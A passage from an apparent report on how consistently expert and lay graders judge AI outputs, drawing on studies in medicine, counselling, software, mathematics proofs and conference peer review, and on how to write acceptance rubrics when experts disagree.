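The lay graders did badly even on the clearest cases. Of the 30 instances of Endorse that both experts had marked as present (last column), the lay majority missed 12. Lay graders also rated replies written as a friend and as a therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. AI graders, which agreed reasonably well with the experts, had found that the friend-like replies endorsed more and reframed less. A company that approves such a system by asking users whether the replies helped would probably not notice this difference.

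### Software

In METR's study, maintainers rejected many AI-written changes that had passed automated tests, but they also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged. Only one maintainer judged each change, so the study reports no kappa. The 68% acceptance rate is the closest thing to a measure of reliability, because it compares a maintainer's verdict with the project's earlier decision.

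That figure comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%. METR's published margins of error do not include this uncertainty. Because of it, a model's reported score of 50% of this baseline could actually be anywhere from about 43% to 63%.

Many of the rejected human changes were close to acceptable. The maintainers rated around 85% of all the human changes as at least 80% of the way to something they would merge, so at least half of the rejected ones must have reached that level. When METR counted any AI or human change that was more than 80% of the way there as a pass, the AI models still scored only about half as well as they did on the automated tests. The maintainers' verdicts on single changes were therefore noisy, but the noise doesn't explain the gap between their verdicts and the test results.

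### Mathematics

The First Proof project has tested several times in 2026 whether mathematicians agree about a proof's validity, as one might expect them to, since a proof is either valid or not. In the project, research mathematicians pose problems they have solved but not yet published.

For the first batch, in February, the organisers left AI developers to assess their own proofs. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind agent that offered proofs for six of the ten problems. Experts unanimously accepted five of them. Five of seven experts accepted the sixth, for Problem 8, which concerns symplectic geometry. The team went with the majority but recorded the result as "Correct?".

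Three outside specialists had accepted the proof before the deadline. A mathematician inside Google then expressed reservations, so the team asked more people and ended up with four specialists and three mathematicians from neighbouring fields. One person in each group considered the proof incomplete. Nobody claimed that it contained an error, but most of the seven thought some steps were sketchy. According to Feng and colleagues, the experts disagreed about whether such a proof was "publishable after minor revisions", which was the team's definition of correct.

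If only three experts had graded Problem 8, their verdict might have looked unanimous too. Three of the seven experts picked at random would all accept the proof 29% of the time (10 of 35 possible trios), and two would both accept it 48% of the time (10 of 21 pairs). The other five proofs had two to four graders each, so their unanimous grades are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear.

Other researchers would have recorded the same split differently. *RMA* (2026), which also had at least three experts judge each First Proof solution, counts a verdict only if it is unanimous and otherwise reports "inconclusive". In *QEDBENCH* (2026), where 48 graders marked university-level proofs, a third expert settles disagreements. Its scale gives 0.25 for a logical failure and 0.9 for an oversight in the exposition. With that scale, the experts on Problem 8 could have shown that they doubted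 the write-up and not the argument.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the company first believed its model's proof for Problem 2 was probably correct, then concluded from the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis that it was wrong. Closer checking can correct a mistake like that, but it could not have settled Problem 8, where the experts already agreed on what the proof contained.

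The organisers ran the grading themselves for the second batch, in June. They recruited 30 referees, three for each of ten new problems, and brought them together at Harvard for two days (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The referees judged 39 proofs from four AI systems, with two or three referees per proof. Random animal names replaced the systems' names. The four grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject, and the first two counted as a pass.

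Some referees asked where the boundaries between the grades lay. The organisers told them to choose minor revisions for a proof with a mathematical error or gap only if they were so confident a mathematician in the field could fix the problem that nobody would need to check the fix. The organisers also ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however poor its writing or citations.

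The editors passed 17 of the 39 proofs, and their summaries describe no case where referees disagreed about whether a proof should pass. One referee asked for minor revisions to a proof of Problem 1 that another found essentially flawless, and the editors chose minor revisions. The referees of one proof of Problem 8 debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The proof relied on a claim that they thought was probably true but that would take substantial work to prove. The editors rejected it, but major revisions would also have counted as a fail.

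A later reuse of the data supports the same conclusion. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) drops one system whose proofs were full of errors. From the other three systems, it keeps only the proofs that every referee found seriously flawed or every referee found flawless, which left 13 flawed proofs and 3 flawless ones. If the dropped system was Princeton's Momus, which failed nine of its ten problems, the editors had failed exactly 13 proofs by the other three, so the referees must have agreed on all 13 failures. They agreed less about which proofs were flawless, since the editors had called five flawless and the referees were unanimous on only three.

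The referees' verdicts were not fully independent, because they could ask each other mathematical questions. They also agreed partly because the organisers did not ask them to grade whether a proof was fit to publish. One passing proof of Problem 2 adapted a published paper, line by line in places, without citing it, and Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would probably reject a human author at once for this. On Problem 7, the referees agreed that one proof was correct but did not meet publication standards. Both proofs would have been much harder to grade under the standard that Google's team used in February.

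The third batch, released in October, replaced the pass grades with a score from −1 to 1. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a proof counts as correct if it scores 0.5 or above, and two or three referees again judged each one. GPT-6 Astra got 7 of the 10 problems right, and a system called ProofCouncil got 9.

### Research papers

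Machine learning conferences have tested more directly whether a second group of experts would make the same decision, though on papers by human authors. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. That year's programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, revisit the results in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43.

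The two committees agreed on 74% of the papers. They accepted 43 and 44 papers, so they would have agreed on about 61% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.33. A paper that one committee accepted had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023), which estimates that a second round of reviewing would replace about half of the accepted papers.

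Each of these decisions drew on several reviewers and a discussion, yet agreement was well below that between two German physicians working alone. Conference reviewers must decide whether a paper is new and important enough for a limited number of places, and many submissions are close to the line. More graders and discussion can't fully make up for a question that leaves so much to judgment.

### A grader's consistency over time

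Graders also disagree with themselves. Jackson and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, had 49 pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. The pathologists repeated a diagnosis of invasive cancer 92% of the time. They repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells that are not cancer, only 53% of the time, not much more than the 43% of the time that two different pathologists agreed on it.

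Graders can generally agree with each other no more often than they repeat their own verdicts. If a doctor accepts a certain answer on seven days out of ten, her verdicts on two different days will match 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A colleague with the same habits would also match her 58% of the time, and colleagues with different habits will on average agree less often. A low kappa can therefore come mostly from individual graders being inconsistent, even when they share a standard.

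The medical, emotional-support and software studies above can't separate the two, because each grader judged each AI output only once. METR's 68% comes closest, since it compares a new verdict with an old one from the same project, but a different maintainer may have made the original decision. If the clinic had its family doctor regrade 100 old answers and he repeated 85 of his verdicts, the true rate at which he repeats them would probably be within about seven points of 85%.

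### What shifts a verdict apart from quality

A confident or polished style can hide faults. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that crowdworkers underestimated the number of factual errors in assertively written AI outputs. Specialists are less easily misled, but AI proofs test their ability to find errors. Abouzaid and colleagues note that the proofs in the second batch tended to explain routine steps in great detail and skim over the hardest ones. One proof for Problem 5 misquoted a known result at the crucial point, and they judged that a non-expert would have had trouble finding the error. Their rule about exposition, which keeps a correct proof from failing because it is badly written, doesn't prevent graders from accepting a wrong proof because it is well written.

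Length is hard to separate from quality. In Chi and colleagues' study, AI graders scored therapist-like replies higher on Soothe than friend-like ones, but the difference was no longer reliable after adjustment for length. Longer replies may comfort people more, or graders may reward length for its own sake. The same ambiguity applies to human graders' scores.

Graders may also react to who they think wrote the output. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 proposed code changes and found that attributes of the submitter were the dominant predictors in models of which changes projects merged, for both human and AI-written code. Experienced contributors probably also write better code, so this does not prove bias, but it is a reason to hide the source, as METR and First Proof did. Style can still reveal the source, and METR warns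 that its maintainers may have guessed it. In Chi and colleagues' study, lay graders picked the right role for a reply 48% of the time, compared with 33% expected from guessing. To measure the bias, a researcher would have to show similar graders the same output under different names.

METR found no sign that maintainers grew stricter or more lenient as they reviewed successive waves of solutions to the same software issue. The chance of acceptance changed by an estimated 1.6 percentage points with each additional wave, but the margin of error runs from about −6 to +9 points per wave, so an effect that adds up over several waves remains possible.

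More time does not guarantee agreement, which was modest in GDPval even though each comparison took an hour. Time matters most when a fault takes work to find. In First Proof's second batch, for example, the referees of the rejected proof of Problem 8 spent a long time trying to fill its gap themselves before they could say how serious it was.

Lack of specialist knowledge has a clearer effect, judging by the endorsements that lay graders missed and how often physicians abstained on hard questions. But it does not explain every split. Similar proportions of specialists (one of four) and mathematicians from neighbouring fields (one of three) withheld approval of the disputed proof from First Proof's first batch.

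### Which tasks produce agreement

Comparing kappas across these studies is risky because the panels, scales and mixes of good and bad outputs differ. Comparisons within a study are safer. The German physicians agreed much more on correctness, which they could check against a written answer, than on difficulty, for which they had no written answer. The two counselling experts agreed more on whether a reply comforted the user than on whether it took the user's side, a judgement that requires more interpretation.

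First Proof suggests that a precise question helps as well. In February, mathematicians disagreed about what was "publishable after minor revisions". In June, they had a working test for the same boundary and seem to have agreed on every pass and fail. The wording doesn't fully explain this agreement, because the editors rejected 19 of the 39 proofs outright, and hopeless proofs are easy to agree on. Borderline outputs are a better test of a criterion, and they become more common as AI systems improve from plainly bad to nearly acceptable.

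The clinic can expect its graders to agree more on some of its three criteria than on others. Grading accuracy is similar to the flashcard task, if someone has looked up the facts about ibuprofen and lisinopril before grading starts. Grading completeness is more like grading the disputed proof, because each grader must decide how much is enough.

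## Why experts disagree: error, missing information and different standards

A kappa or an ICC measures how much graders disagree, but the clinic needs to know why they disagree before it can act. In 2026, two teams studied why experts disagree when they grade AI health advice. One studied three psychiatrists and attributed their disagreement to conflicting professional standards. The other re-analysed verdicts from 186 physicians and found that missing information was the best-supported cause.

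### Three causes and their remedies

A verdict is an error if the grader would withdraw it after a careful second look, using the same facts and standard. Suppose the family doctor thinks an answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril must mention the kidneys, but he is tired and accepts one without noticing that it leaves them out. Collecting more verdicts works well against such errors because a second doctor is unlikely to make the same mistake.

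Graders can disagree when a verdict depends on a fact about the case that they don't have, because each fills the gap with an assumption. The patient never said whether she takes a diuretic, so the pharmacist may picture a woman of seventy on three blood-pressure drugs while the family doctor pictures a healthy woman of forty. More graders would only bring more assumptions. Adding the missing facts to the case helps, but the AI system needs them too, or graders may fail its answer for ignoring facts it wasn't given.

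Graders have different standards if they would still disagree after seeing all the facts and having plenty of time to consider them. The clinic's dispute over whether replies about headaches should list alarming symptoms is an example. Somebody, probably the medical director, has to choose between the two standards.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They divide the causes of disagreement more finely: error, ambiguity (the instructions lack detail), impossibility (the item itself lacks information), subjectivity, and identity (the grader is the wrong kind of person for the task). They recommend clearer instructions for both ambiguity and subjectivity, which makes sense because an ambiguous criterion leaves each grader to apply a personal standard. *Beyond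 Consensus* (2026) summarises a similar, older list: sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity.

Misjudging why graders disagree can be expensive and unfair to them. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated every label with low agreement as an error and refused to pay large numbers of workers. Such widespread disagreement more likely meant that the task was ambiguous or impossible. If so, new workers would have disagreed just as much.

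### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Another set of terms classifies disagreements by how the judgments differ. Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, summarise the terms they developed with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, using the example of two judges who sentence the same ten offenders. If one judge's sentences are longer on average, the difference is level noise. If the judges would rank the offenders differently, because one is harder on repeat offenders and the other on people who hurt the vulnerable, the difference is pattern noise. Occasion noise is the variation in one judge's sentences from day to day. Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, count occasion noise as a kind of pattern noise and call the pattern noise that persists stable pattern noise.

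The clinic's three graders each scored four answers from 0 to 10. The squared differences between each score and the mean score for that answer add up to 14. The family doctor's average score was 6, the pharmacist's 6.25 and the emergency physician's 5.75, so level noise, the differences between graders' averages, accounts for only 4 × (0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.5 of the 14. The other 13.5 comes from disagreements about particular answers. For instance, the pharmacist gave answer D an 8 and answer B a 5, while the emergency physician gave D a 4 and B a 7. Without a second round of grading, the clinic can't tell how much of the 13.5 is stable and how much would change if the same graders scored the answers again.

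The kind of noise can help identify the cause of a disagreement. Occasion noise, where the same grader judges the same case differently at different times, usually points to error because neither the case nor the grader's training has changed. The grader may also have changed her mind about the standard. Occasion noise can be large even among specialists. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey in which surgeons judged the same written cases on two occasions. On 12 of the 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the answers were reversed.

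Level noise may come from a stricter standard, or from a grader misreading the scale the same way every time. Pattern noise can come from error, missing information or different standards. A grader may be wrong about one drug, imagine a different patient, or care more about one kind of risk. Sibony and Sunstein emphasize the last cause, saying that pattern noise reflects people's values, preferences and tastes.

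### Three psychiatrists

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists grade 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The messages ranged from mild to severe and from vague to blunt. Each message risked drawing a particular kind of harmful reply, such as one that supports suicidal thoughts or goes along with a delusion. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 replies each, and the psychiatrists did not know which model wrote each reply.

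The psychiatrists scored eight qualities from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), with a written description for each score. Before working alone, they spent 90 minutes together in a calibration session, where they went through the scales, graded practice replies and discussed their differences.

| Quality | ICC for one grader | Mean, psychiatrist A | Mean, psychiatrist B | Mean, psychiatrist C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
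| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Jafari and colleagues count an ICC below 0.40 as poor, and the ICC for every quality is well below that. Even when all three psychiatrists' scores were averaged, the ICC was only 0.22 to 0.56. This may be partly because the replies varied little in quality. The harm scores in particular cluster near the top of the scale.

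Psychiatrists disagreed most about high-risk replies. On a five-point scale, their scores differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.60 points when the risk was reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.57 when it was self-harm, and 0.46 when the reply was about ADHD. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points.

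The most revealing scores are for boundaries, which covers how clearly a reply communicates the AI's role and limits and whether it advises professional help when needed. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2, while psychiatrist A gave a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s. In the interviews afterwards, C said a reply earned a high score only if it told the user outright that it was an AI and not a professional. C reasoned that an AI system can't know how isolated a user is or whom the user might consult. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

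Jafari and colleagues conclude that this is a conflict of values that no rubric could remove, but the rubric probably contributed to it. A score of 2 is only for replies that have "no disclaimer" and also overstep into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends a therapist without overstepping, but never mentions being an AI, fits neither description. C seems to have graded such replies by the missing disclaimer, and A by the recommendation.

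Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues took to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. But consistent differences in strictness are enough to produce a negative alpha. If three graders ignored the replies and always gave a 2, a 3 and a 4 respectively, two scores for the same reply would never match. Two scores drawn at random from the whole pool would match a third of the time, because both could come from the same grader. Observed disagreement would then be 1.5 times chance disagreement, and alpha would be −0.5. Similarly, C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 to nearly every reply.

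C was strict mainly about boundaries and empathy, and judged the replies safer than either colleague did. C gave the highest harm scores of the three, and in the rubric published by Jafari and colleagues, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm. Jafari and colleagues nevertheless treat the high scores as a sign that C saw more danger in the replies, which they find consistent with C's low scores elsewhere.

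Missing information also came up in the interviews as a source of disagreement. Psychiatrist B said that the same reply might suit one patient and harm another, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." The share of disagreement due to plain error is unknown because nobody graded the same reply twice.

### The HealthBench re-analysis

HealthBench is a collection of AI answers to health questions, with physicians' yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer meets a given criterion. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) re-analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one of 34 criteria. Nearly all cases had verdicts from exactly two physicians, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

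Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a statistical model that divides the variance in the verdicts among three sources:

verdict = overall pass rate + effect of the physician + effect of the criterion + residual

The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance, so level noise was small. The criterion accounted for 15.8% and the residual for 81.8%. A typical physician's pass rate was within about seven percentage points of the average, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the share of split cases by only 0.06 points.

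The residual is interpreted as pattern noise plus occasion noise, but it also includes differences between cases, because the model has no term for the case. When both physicians fail a dreadful answer, their agreement ends up in the residual together with the disagreements.

Two published figures let us estimate how much of the variance is common to graders of the same case. The pass rate was 77%, so two verdicts picked at random would differ 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of the time. Pairs of physicians who judged the same case differed about 22% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore 1 − 0.22/0.354, or about 0.38, so roughly 38% of the variance is shared. The criterion accounts for 15.8 percentage points of that, and the other 22 or so come from differences between answers that both graders noticed. Subtracting those 22 points from the 82% residual, which includes them, leaves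 about 60% of the variance for pattern and occasion noise.

Borgohain and Mariathas had little success predicting which cases physicians would disagree on. Medical specialty, answer length and the wording of the criterion hardly helped. Physicians agreed more on clearly good and clearly bad answers, but this is partly arithmetic, since few physicians can disagree about an answer that nearly all of them pass.

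Missing information did better. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Kind of question | Cases that split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% | comparison group |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

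The odds of a split are the number of split cases divided by the number of other cases. They are 28/72 = 0.39 for questions with missing context and 13.2/86.8 = 0.15 for questions with no uncertainty. The odds are about 2.55 times as high when context is missing, although the share of split cases only roughly doubles, from 13.2% to 28%.

Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference to whether physicians agreed. Two physicians who both know that the evidence on a treatment is unsettled can easily agree on whether an answer mentions this. But if the question leaves out the patient's age and other drugs, they first have to guess what a good answer would be.

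The tags explain only about 3% of the variation in whether graders split on a case. The comparison is also between different questions, and physicians may have graded the answers to those questions on different criteria, some harder to apply than others. A direct test would give the missing facts to one group of graders and withhold them from another.

### Why the two studies differ

The two sets of graders had more similar levels of disagreement than the conclusions suggest. Chance-corrected agreement was about 0.38 in HealthBench, and the psychiatrists' ICC was 0.27 with all eight qualities pooled. The two sets differed more in how much strictness varied from grader to grader. By a rough calculation from the published scores, differences between the psychiatrists' averages account for well over half of the variance in the boundaries scores, while physician identity accounts for 2.4% of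 the variance in HealthBench.

The form of the question probably explains much of this. A narrow criterion specifies what the grader should look for, so a physician who believes that every answer needs an AI disclaimer cannot act on that belief when the criterion is whether the answer recommends emergency care. Rating "Boundaries" on a five-point scale encouraged C to apply the same belief to all 360 replies. Strictness also shows up more readily on a five-point scale, because a demanding grader can take a point off every reply, whereas on a yes-or-no criterion it affects only borderline replies.

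One grader's unusual reading of a scale also matters more when there are few graders. C supplied a third of all the scores, so C's reading of one scale could dominate the result. A grader like C would have little effect in a group of 186 physicians.

The 2.4% does not show that physicians share a standard. If the emergency physician is stricter than her colleagues about urgent symptoms and more relaxed about drug interactions, her overall pass rate could be average, and her different standard would appear only in the residual. Each team found the cause of disagreement that its method could detect. Borgohain and Mariathas had no interviews in which to look for different standards, and Jafari and colleagues did not vary how much the psychiatrists knew about the user.

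### Is disagreement just noise?

People who average experts' scores often do so on the assumption that disagreement is noise around a right answer. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every output has a correct score.
2. Each grader's score is the correct score plus an error.
3. The errors of different graders are independent and do not lean in a common direction.
4. The errors therefore cancel out as the number of graders grows, and the average approaches the correct score.

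The argument works well for Sibony and Sunstein's example of sales forecasts. Ten analysts predict next year's sales, and a year later everyone can see who was wrong. Premise 3 can fail if the analysts all tend to be too optimistic, but there is still a correct number.

Premise 1 is harder to defend for many acceptance tests. Dlugos and colleagues separate predictive judgements, which aim at a true value, from evaluative ones, such as a criminal sentence, which have no true value. In a critical review of the book, Prospect's reviewer asks what the "signal" is supposed to be if all variation in judgement is noise. Disagreement between two people shows that at least one of them is wrong only if they are answering the same question.

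If C gives a reply with no disclaimer a 2 for boundaries and A gives it a 4, the average is 3. The rubric reserves that score for replies with a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", and both psychiatrists could confirm that this reply has none. Adding more graders would not help, because the average would depend on which psychiatrists the researchers recruited. It would drift towards 2 if most of them thought like C and towards 4 if most thought like A.

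A stable average does not show that premise 1 is true either. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 15 experts rated simulated counselling sessions. The ICC for overall quality was 0.25 for one expert and an estimated 0.84 for the panel's average. A high ICC for the average means that a similar panel would produce a similar average, whether or not a correct score exists.

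Sibony and Sunstein's second argument doesn't depend on premise 1. In a study they cite, the average prison sentence was seven years, but two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years on average. That is unfair to defendants even if no sentence is uniquely correct, because the outcome depends on which judge they happen to get. A clinic has the same reason to treat its patients consistently. But this argument supports having one standard, and the clinic can choose one openly instead of averaging several.

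Jafari and colleagues go further and call the conflict over boundaries irreducible. They doubt that more discussion would help, because it might produce conformity instead of independent judgement, and because one psychiatrist would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. Three graders are too few to establish this, because with only one psychiatrist for each outlook, there is no way to separate C's emphasis on cultural context from C's personal reading of the scale. Nobody asked the three to agree on a rule about disclaimers and then grade again. Jafari and colleagues describe the result as an existence proof that needs replication with other panels.

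Another study suggests that a rule can greatly reduce disagreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six licensed clinicians grade 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. After training, three clinicians judged each conversation with a 30-item form, and alpha was 0.77. The study's rubric settles the question that divided the psychiatrists by classing a chatbot's failure to disclose that it is an AI as "suboptimal" but with low potential for harm. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an earlier version of the test, in which clinicians with limited training matched each other on only 36% to 48% of ratings, depending on the topic.

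The comparison is loose because the conversations, scales and training differed, and the six clinicians worked for the same company. Serious disagreements also remained. When two clinicians disagreed, most often one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". A clinician who follows the rule on disclosure may not agree with it. The people who wrote the rubric chose the standard, so the disagreement may have moved from grading to writing the rubric.

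Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, also argue that disagreement can reflect legitimate differences in judgement. Nine experts had scored AI-written business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness, and the researchers adapted a small language model to imitate each of them. They expected the model to do better when given the expert's own description of how he or she scored, but it did worse for seven of the nine experts and better for only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. Other possible explanations are that a small model makes poor use of such descriptions, or that the experts, who wrote them after scoring, were rationalising.

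In the same study, however, some of the disagreement between experts is probably error or drift rather than a clash of settled standards. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, and the rest had moved by one point. The sample may have been tiny, though. Lin and colleagues do not report its size, but the published percentages (37.5%, 25% and 37.5%) match three, two and three scores out of eight.

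### Finding the cause of a split

Having graders judge the same items again is the simplest way to detect error, but researchers rarely do it. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers that found only 56 reporting whether graders repeated their own verdicts.

Graders can also review the reasons for their labels. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled how pairs of sentences relate in meaning and explained each label. Later they judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses these data to define an individual error as a label whose explanation is no longer accepted by the person who gave it. If graders on both sides of a disagreement still stand by their reasons, inattention is an unlikely cause, although they may be relying on different assumptions about the facts.

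The clinic could combine these checks. Suppose two graders disagreed on 100 answers. The clinic returns 50 to the same graders unchanged and the other 50 with the patient's age, diagnoses and drug list. If the graders now agree on 10 of the unchanged answers and 30 of those with added information, then about 10 in 50 disagreements disappear on a second reading alone, and about 20 more came from missing information. For the 20 that remain, the medical director can read the graders' reasons and look for a requirement that one grader applies and the other rejects.

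## Writing acceptance criteria when experts do not agree

When one grader applies a requirement that another rejects, somebody has to decide whether it belongs in the rubric. The decision is easier to defend if it is made before grading starts, when nobody knows which outputs will fail as a result. Developers of recent AI tests have used several procedures for drafting, selecting and revising criteria, and medicine and educational testing have older, more formal ones. Some criteria remain disputed even after these procedures, and the clinic then has to choose how to handle them.

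### From first draft to finished rubric

Suppose the clinic starts again with the ibuprofen question. The family doctor, the pharmacist and the emergency physician each list what a good reply must contain, without seeing each other's lists. Only the pharmacist lists the kidney warning, and her colleagues accept it on reading it, so they had overlooked it. Only the emergency physician lists the symptoms that call for urgent care, and the family doctor objects, so the clinic learns before anyone grades a reply that these two have different standards. If the three had worked from a shared draft, they might not have raised either point.

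*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI systems understand office documents, deliberately varied the starting point for its criteria. Some authors wrote criteria independently of the model answer, some derived them from it, and others worked in layers across organisations. A criterion derived from a model answer can turn one expert's habit into a requirement. To guard against this, *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written software documentation, requires separate evidence for every criterion, because the AI agents that draft the criteria may come across the text that human maintainers eventually published.

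Using AI to draft criteria is now common because it is cheap. In *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026), language models use medical guidelines to propose the questions that a competent doctor would ask in each of 5,200 invented patient cases, and experts then prune the list. This saves the experts time, but they all start from the same list, so they don't get the early warning about differing standards that the clinic had.

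The next step is to split the drafts into single requirements. A grader can't answer yes or no to "explains the risks and tells the patient what to do" if the reply does only one of the two. *PRBench*, the legal and financial benchmark, requires each criterion to cover one aspect, be either true or false, and contain all the information a grader needs. "Gives the correct maximum dose" fails the last rule because the grader has to look the dose up. Shaik and colleagues' experts reliably wrote correct answers but needed several attempts to write usable criteria. Their drafts included criteria that were duplicated, compound, ambiguous or too broad, and some that only restated the question.

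Compound criteria can also pass review. One finance criterion in *PRBench* requires a response to state all four listed steps and carries the maximum weight of 10. A response that states three of the steps gets the same credit as one that states none.

Next in Gong and colleagues' procedure, three experts independently vote to keep or delete each criterion and add comments. A criterion is kept if at least two experts vote for it. The team then merges overlapping criteria and rewords the remaining ones in line with the comments, so the experts have voted on a draft, not the final wording.

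Requiring two votes out of three is a sensible filter for criteria that nearly every specialist would keep or nearly every specialist would delete. For contested criteria, the result depends largely on chance, and the finished rubric doesn't show which criteria were contested. If a share *q* of specialists would keep a criterion, three specialists picked at random keep it with probability 3*q*² − 2*q*³. For *q* = 0.9, that probability is 97%, and two separate panels would reach different results only 5% of the time. For *q* = 0.6, it is 65%, and two panels would differ 46% of the time.

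Voting also can't add a criterion that nobody proposed. Liu and colleagues look for missing criteria by comparing several anonymous AI outputs. If one output covers something that the others and the draft rubric leave out, an AI agent checks whether it matters to the reader. The agent also notes needs that none of the outputs meets, since every system may miss the same thing. The clinic could do this in an afternoon with five replies to the ibuprofen question.

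Someone who did not write the criteria should then review them. In *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on simulated office work, 71 experts proposed editing, removing, merging or splitting AI-drafted criteria and rated each criterion from critical to optional. The ratings are useful because experts who agree that a criterion is valid may still disagree on whether a reply should fail for missing it.

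Reviewers and authors will not settle every dispute, so someone else must decide the rest. A third reviewer decides when two reviewers disagree about one of Shaik and colleagues' simpler questions. Liu and colleagues have one AI model defend the rubric while a model from a different family criticizes it. The exchange ends when the critic accepts the rubric or the exchange reaches a length limit. The longest exchange the team inspected had 28 messages after the opening critique.

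In *HealthBench Professional* (2026), OpenAI's benchmark of real clinician chats, three or more physicians adjudicate the criteria over three phases. That much attention is easier to give to a small set. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports that HealthBench Professional has 525 cases. The original HealthBench had 5,000 conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark. Adjudication produces one rubric, but unless the physicians also publish their votes, a reader can't tell a unanimous criterion from one that two physicians accepted over a third's objection.

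The rubric still needs a trial on real outputs. In the suicide-risk study, Bentley and colleagues checked agreement after every 30 conversations. Alpha was 0.81 after the first 30 and 0.78 after 60, close to the final 0.77. If alpha had been low after the first 30, they could have retrained the graders or fixed the rubric before grading the rest.

Of the 229 disagreements, 27.5% were between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", and 22.3% were between "best practice" and "suboptimal". The second kind suggests that neighbouring ratings need clearer definitions. Those are less likely to help with the first kind, where one clinician may have missed something or the two may want opposite things from the chatbot.

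Criteria can go through many rounds of revision without producing high agreement. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress. Clinicians described what a chatbot should and should not do in 72 scenarios, and the team condensed these descriptions into criteria, which they refined over 11 rounds of review, discussion and trial scoring. When three clinicians applied the final 22 criteria, their agreement (alpha) was 0.55, partly because they disagreed about when a criterion applied.

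The clinic should measure final agreement on replies that were not used to revise the rubric. After the graders have argued over a reply for an hour, they will probably agree on it whatever the rubric contains.

### What a 93.9% endorsement rate does not show

A second expert edited each rubric in *PRBench* and gave its author feedback. An independent expert then marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gave a short written reason. "Agree" meant that the criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant to the task. The independent experts marked 93.9% of the criteria "agree".

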